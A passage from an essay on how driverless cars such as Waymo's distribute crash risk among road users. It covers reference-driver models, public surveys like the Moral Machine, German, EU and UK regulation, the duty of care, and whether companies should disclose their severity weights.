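On these rounded figures, any approach below about 16 mph would have avoided the collision. At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would have taken three and a half seconds longer to cover 200 meters, and it had no passenger to delay. This calculation is made in hindsight, and only a crawl removes the danger completely. To choose a speed between a crawl and 17 mph, a designer has to decide how much delay on every such street is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk to children.

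Waymo's comparison with a human driver cannot help with that decision, because the model behind it, NIEON, estimates when an attentive driver would react to a threat and takes the approach speed as given. Koopman criticizes the model for covering only what happens once a conflict is visible, and wants tests of whether a car has already slowed down because its surroundings are risky. NHTSA's investigators similarly asked whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children.

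### What the engineers can reply

Engineers can point out that weighting kinds of collision is different from ranking people. A pedestrian counts for more than a car's bodywork because nothing protects the pedestrian, and the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning and a passenger at night. This answers Urmson's example of the convict and the nun, but the distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Teller and Lombrozo suggest that hitting a police car or ambulance might count as worse than hitting another vehicle, which gives weight to the occupants' jobs, or at least to the public's need for them.

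Differences in physical vulnerability are harder to handle. Goodall cites research finding that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and a woman 28% more likely than a man. A planner that minimized expected deaths as precisely as possible would use these differences, and would sometimes steer risk toward young men. Most people would probably want engineers to leave out age and sex, but that is also a value judgment, because it accepts slightly more expected deaths for the sake of equal treatment.

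Another reply is that every safety product trades one thing against another, so driverless cars deserve no special suspicion. This is true. At the federal values Goodall quotes, preventing one death is worth about 700,000 hours of travel time, or 80 years, and officials use such figures to choose which roads to improve. But anyone who defends the engineers against a charge of callousness in this way also accepts the critics' main claim, that someone has decided how much safety to trade for other things.

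The best reply is that a large enough fall in risk can benefit every group. In the invented table above, people in small cars suffer five injuries when driverless cars shift away from trucks, but 20 when humans drive. Waymo's actual record also suggests broad gains, since injury crashes have fallen at least as much for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as they have overall. People who would be safer under either design than with human drivers have much less reason to complain. But the record sorts crashes by type of road user and collision, so it can't show whether a smaller group, such as children near schools, has gained less. A gain for everyone also leaves open how to divide it, including the choice between four and five injuries.

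### When the weights are learned

Much of this argument assumes that engineers write down a weight, but most of Waymo's driving system is now trained from data, and a system trained that way may not contain one.

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), the political scientist Heather Roff agrees with the engineers that trolley cases are a distraction, but points out that if a car learns from rewards, someone has to define those rewards. When objectives conflict, as comfort and saving energy can, engineers must also choose how to trade them off. On moral questions, she writes, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

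So the judgment moves from the cost function to the training. It lies both in the penalties and in the choice of which human driving to copy, since a car trained on people who squeeze past cyclists will learn to do the same. The biggest change is that the judgment becomes harder to find afterwards. Goodall favored explicit risk calculations partly because investigators could trace them after a crash and adjust the weights. With a learned system, investigators would have to infer the weights from the cars' behavior, for instance by comparing how much room they leave cyclists and vans over thousands of passes.

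### The driver Waymo measures against

A trained system also needs a test, and whoever sets the test decides what counts as good driving. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a computer model of how a "careful and competent" human avoids crashes. Waymo uses it to assess its cars. Unlike NIEON, ReD also models the driver's choice to brake, swerve or do both, and Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and slows down early.

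Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research version. The simulated driver repeatedly imagines how the next few seconds might go and prefers plans that keep it:

- near its desired speed,
- in its lane and on the road,
- free of harsh braking and steering,
- out of collisions, or at least in slower ones,
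- far enough from other vehicles to have a way out.

The model trades these against one another, much as a planner does with a cost function. At low speeds it usually brakes, because braking loses little speed. At higher speeds it tends to swerve. The researchers tuned the trade-offs by hand until the model behaved like people in earlier studies and in a British driving simulator. It then matched Canadian drivers fairly well in a test at an intersection they had not tuned it for.

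A model built to match human drivers also reproduces their failures. In one simulator test, an oncoming car drifted straight at the driver. Most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 52%, but they kept the weaker planner because it behaved more like a human. They also built in the assumption that other drivers will follow the rules. Without it, the model avoided nearly every crash at the intersection but was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic.

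Those are sensible choices for describing human drivers. Using the resulting model as a standard adds a value judgment, because it means adopting the tradeoff people already accept between making progress on the road and avoiding rare crashes. A company could treat that tradeoff as a minimum and demand far better from its cars, and Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars do far better overall. A model of human behavior cannot determine how much better is good enough.

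The published tests also leave out the people most at risk. All three involve a conflict with one other vehicle, and the model measures a collision's severity by the relative speed of impact, so the tests don't address whether a pedestrian should count for more than a car. Schumann and colleagues say that the model would need further work on perception to represent someone stepping into the road. They add that the model's preferences about acceptable driving, such as when to enter another driver's lane, come from English-speaking countries and may not suit other places.

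## Who should make these judgments, and how openly

The companies that build driverless cars now make most of these judgments themselves. The main alternatives are to ask the public, have experts and legislators write rules, or rely on the duty of care, the legal obligation road users already have to take reasonable care not to injure others.

### Asking the public

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, describes six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

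People wanted other people's cars to minimize deaths, but far fewer wanted to own such a car themselves. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives.

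A government could require every driverless car to minimize deaths, but most participants opposed that too. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his coauthors therefore warned that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars. The warning applies less to robotaxis, because passengers don't buy the car or choose its software, though they could still choose a rival service.

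From June 2016, the Moral Machine put similar questions to the whole world as an online game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and the player chose which. The researchers varied nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
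- young or old
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones, so players saved the young about three times in four.

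The researchers also sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern combines Latin America with France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Players in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more. This is a good reason not to copy the results into software, since cars would reproduce the inequality.

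The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and his coauthors wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive, and need not follow public opinion even on sparing children. They hoped governments would hold proper consultations. Yet they also looked forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community had settled them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive, but that related work proposed automating decisions by aggregating people's opinions. Goodall told Scientific American that the public had suggested some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals".

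### When equal treatment is an option

The most serious objection to the Moral Machine is that it doesn't let players treat people equally. A player who thinks a car should ignore sex still has to kill either the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. In the group that had to choose, as in the Moral Machine, 87.7% saved women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

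In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 people, where they reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for that option fell for some attributes, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

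The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to state how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most attributes that had seemed important in the game, including age, still did, but players now wanted the car to ignore social status. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have nudged people toward repeating them. But over 99% moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar when the team counted only sliders that players had moved.

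Telling a car to treat people equally also does not specify what it should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) offered 102 people specific rules that ignore who the victims are. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim.

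| Share who wanted the car to ignore | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The newer study is small, but both studies found that people want cars to ignore gender and status and are divided about age. A representative Swedish survey of 1,317 people by Habla and colleagues, quoted by Healthcare Economist (2024), also found that people gave more weight to child pedestrians.

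People agree less about what an impartial car should do. In three experiments by Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), many people favored giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival, even with one person on one side and many on the other. That conflicts with the strong preference for saving more lives among Moral Machine respondents. Because people's answers change this much with the options they are given, they are a poor source of exact severity weights.

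### Surveys about ordinary driving

A better survey would ask about the choices a planner makes all the time. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in a representative German sample to position a driverless car between two other road users. The chance of a collision was small, and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

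On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two of the slider's 99 steps for each extra person. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash so that a crash would kill fewer people. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the driverless car, even though this put them at greater risk. The reluctance to sacrifice oneself in the 2015 surveys may therefore be weaker when people face a small added risk instead of certain death.

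Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and most people in every country did not simply minimize the probability of an accident. This is more encouraging for a common standard than the Moral Machine's clusters. But it doesn't account for the people a popular rule would put at a disadvantage. Someone driving alone, for example, might reasonably object if every driverless car moved a little closer to them.

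### Rules written by experts and legislators

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led its 14 members, who, according to Traffic Technology Today, included engineers, philosophers, theologians, and representatives of consumers and industry. The rules put human life above property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission allowed that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but it said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

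The ban on using age goes against the Moral Machine's results. Awad and his coauthors warned of a backlash if a car ever sacrificed children under such a rule. But protecting a minority from a popular preference is one reason to have rules, and older people would have good grounds to object if software valued their lives less.

Germany wrote some of these judgments into law in 2021. A driverless car there must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says the law put Germany in the lead worldwide, but also refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The law does not settle whether a car may hit one person to save several, or how much room it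 should leave a cyclist on an ordinary street.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission came closer to addressing the second question in 2020. Krügel and Uhl point to two of its recommendations, that cars should adapt their behavior around vulnerable road users and that designers should consider how driving continually distributes risk. These recommendations are not binding, unlike the EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles. Those rules repeat the German ban on weighing personal characteristics and forbid manufacturers to rank the lives of people outside the car below the lives of those inside.

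Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo uses the same phrase for its reference driver. In June 2025, the government began collecting evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compared UN, EU, German and British rules and found the act's treatment of risk the most consistent, but also generic. The principles will therefore determine whether Britain regulates who bears the risk or only the amount of risk.

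In the United States, federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but no federal rule governs how software divides risk among road users. In its 2016 guidance, the federal government asked companies to explain how they handled ethical considerations, but it dropped that item the following year. A UN forum adopted a global framework for automated driving in June 2026, S&P Global reports. The framework's draft relied on manufacturers' safety management instead of explicit performance measures, according to the law firm Sidley, so it would leave much of the judgment with the companies.

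In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge ordinary traffic situations and found that they tended to agree even when they held different moral theories. But agreeing that a driver behaved badly is much easier than agreeing on how many seconds saved would justify a given risk to a child.

### The duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks society has already made most of these judgments. His proposal, developed with colleagues at Ford and described in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), is that a driverless car should obey traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision. If someone else creates a danger, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them "without dragging anybody else into it".

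If a cyclist runs a red light and crosses in front of the car, the car brakes, and it may cross a double yellow line if the other lane is empty. It may not swerve into an oncoming car, even if hitting the cyclist would probably do more harm, because the oncoming driver has obeyed the law and had no part in the conflict. The proposal resembles the German commission's protection for people who are not involved. Unlike a rule that minimizes expected harm, it does not let a car endanger a bystander just to lower the total.

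Gerdes's principle is less helpful when nobody is at fault. Suppose a falling branch knocks two cyclists off their bikes. They lie on opposite sides of the lane, and the car cannot stop in time but could steer around either one. Both were riding lawfully, both are already involved, and the car owes each of them the same care. The principle rules out hitting a third person on the sidewalk but does not settle which cyclist to avoid. A designer has to add a rule to the duty of care, such as braking in a straight line, choosing at random or minimizing expected harm. Straight-line braking is the simplest, and it is close to the rule participants liked best in the 2025 study.

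Ordinary driving raises the same difficulty more often. A car may have to decide how much room to give a cyclist and an oncoming driver who are both obeying the law. Gerdes says the duty of care reduces to a few simple rules, including a safe following distance and a "reasonable and prudent speed". Deciding what is reasonable takes a value judgment. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

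The advantage of Gerdes's approach is that legislators, judges and juries make these judgments in public and can revise them. But a court usually sees one crash at a time. If a fleet's lane position slightly raises injuries among people in small cars, each injured person may be unable to show that the car did anything unreasonable.

The news site Streetsblog USA objects that the approach makes a cyclist's protection depend on traffic laws that vary. In nearly a dozen states, cyclists may legally ride through a red light after slowing and checking that the way is clear, but elsewhere this is illegal. Streetsblog exaggerates in suggesting that Gerdes would let the car "plow into" a cyclist who broke the law, since he says the car must still do all it can to avoid a collision. But it is right that his proposal would carry over whatever bias toward motorists the law has.

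### The case for and against disclosure

Companies could publish these judgments or keep them private, no matter who makes them. The main argument for publishing is that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to the rules a driverless car follows when it passes them. Unlike passengers, they cannot switch to another company's cars, so they can object only through politics or the courts, and to do that they need to know the rules.

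There are also substantial arguments against openness. Gerdes thinks a manufacturer that designed a car to take one life to save five would probably face significant liability. Jurors can react badly to such calculations. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion over a fuel-tank fire, though a judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each death in such fires at $200,000 and worked out a cost of $2.40 per car. Lawyers could show a jury a published table of severity weights in the same way.

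The public can easily misread a remark about whom a car should save, as Mercedes-Benz found in October 2016. *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, as saying that a car that could be sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car". He reasoned that the car had more control over what happened to its passengers than to anyone else. News outlets reported that Mercedes would sacrifice pedestrians to protect its customers. Its parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives.

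The episode shows why companies prefer to say little, but it is weak evidence against careful disclosure. Von Hugo stated a general principle in an interview without giving the probabilities or limits that would have shown how often it mattered. Daimler then denied that any weighing takes place, which is hard to reconcile with software that has to compare different collisions. People who later learned of that comparison would have more reason to distrust the company than if it had explained the comparison at the start.

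Waymo publishes its crash data, but not severity weights or the penalties it uses in training. Outsiders can therefore count the pedestrians its cars have injured, but they cannot tell how much delay Waymo would accept to injure fewer.

In October 2025, an interviewer at a TechCrunch conference asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she answered, adding that the company expects a fatal crash eventually and plans for it. Streetsblog saw this as a utilitarian attitude that treats fewer deaths as good enough, when protected bike lanes and other street changes could prevent deaths altogether. Admitting that a fatal crash will happen is more honest than promising that none will, and a company can plan for one while supporting safer streets. But Mawakana was only predicting that people will accept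 such a death, and they cannot properly consent to a risk without knowing how the company divides it among them.

Her prediction may also be optimistic. In two experiments on crash dilemmas, *Humans, machines, and double standards* found that people judged human drivers more leniently than driverless cars for the same actions. A company that waits until after a death to explain its choices will be explaining them to people who judge it more harshly than they would a human driver.

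### A planner with its terms in the open

In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich showed that rules for distributing risk can be written explicitly into a planner's code. They described their planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, released the software publicly, and tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For each possible path, it estimates the risk to every road user from the probability of a collision and the likely injury. It then scores the path on the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, how unequal the risks are, and who is responsible for the danger. It also sets a maximum acceptable risk.

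An invented example shows why the choice among these principles matters. The numbers are units of expected harm.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Worst-off person | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

A planner that minimizes total risk takes path A and leaves the cyclist with most of the danger. One that minimizes the risk to the worst-off person takes path B. One that only equalizes risk takes path C, which is worse than B for everybody, so equality cannot sensibly be the only aim. If the planner minimizes the total risk plus the worst-off person's risk multiplied by some weight, it switches from A to B once that weight passes 0.5. A regulator or a cyclists' organization could argue about that weight without knowing anything else about the software.

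*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) discusses the argument that a driverless car could accept more than an equal share of the risk because drivers bring more danger to the road than cyclists and pedestrians do. In the example, this argument would favor B over A, even though B quadruples the passenger's risk and slightly raises the total risk.

People wrote the formula that Geisslinger's planner uses, so it can be published. A system like Waymo's is mostly learned from data, and publishing its millions of parameters would not help a cyclist understand it. Waymo could instead publish how its cars behave, such as how much room they leave cyclists at different speeds or how fast they pass a school at drop-off time. Those figures would not reveal every tradeoff, but people outside the company could understand them, compare them with a public standard and ask for changes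 before anyone was hurt.
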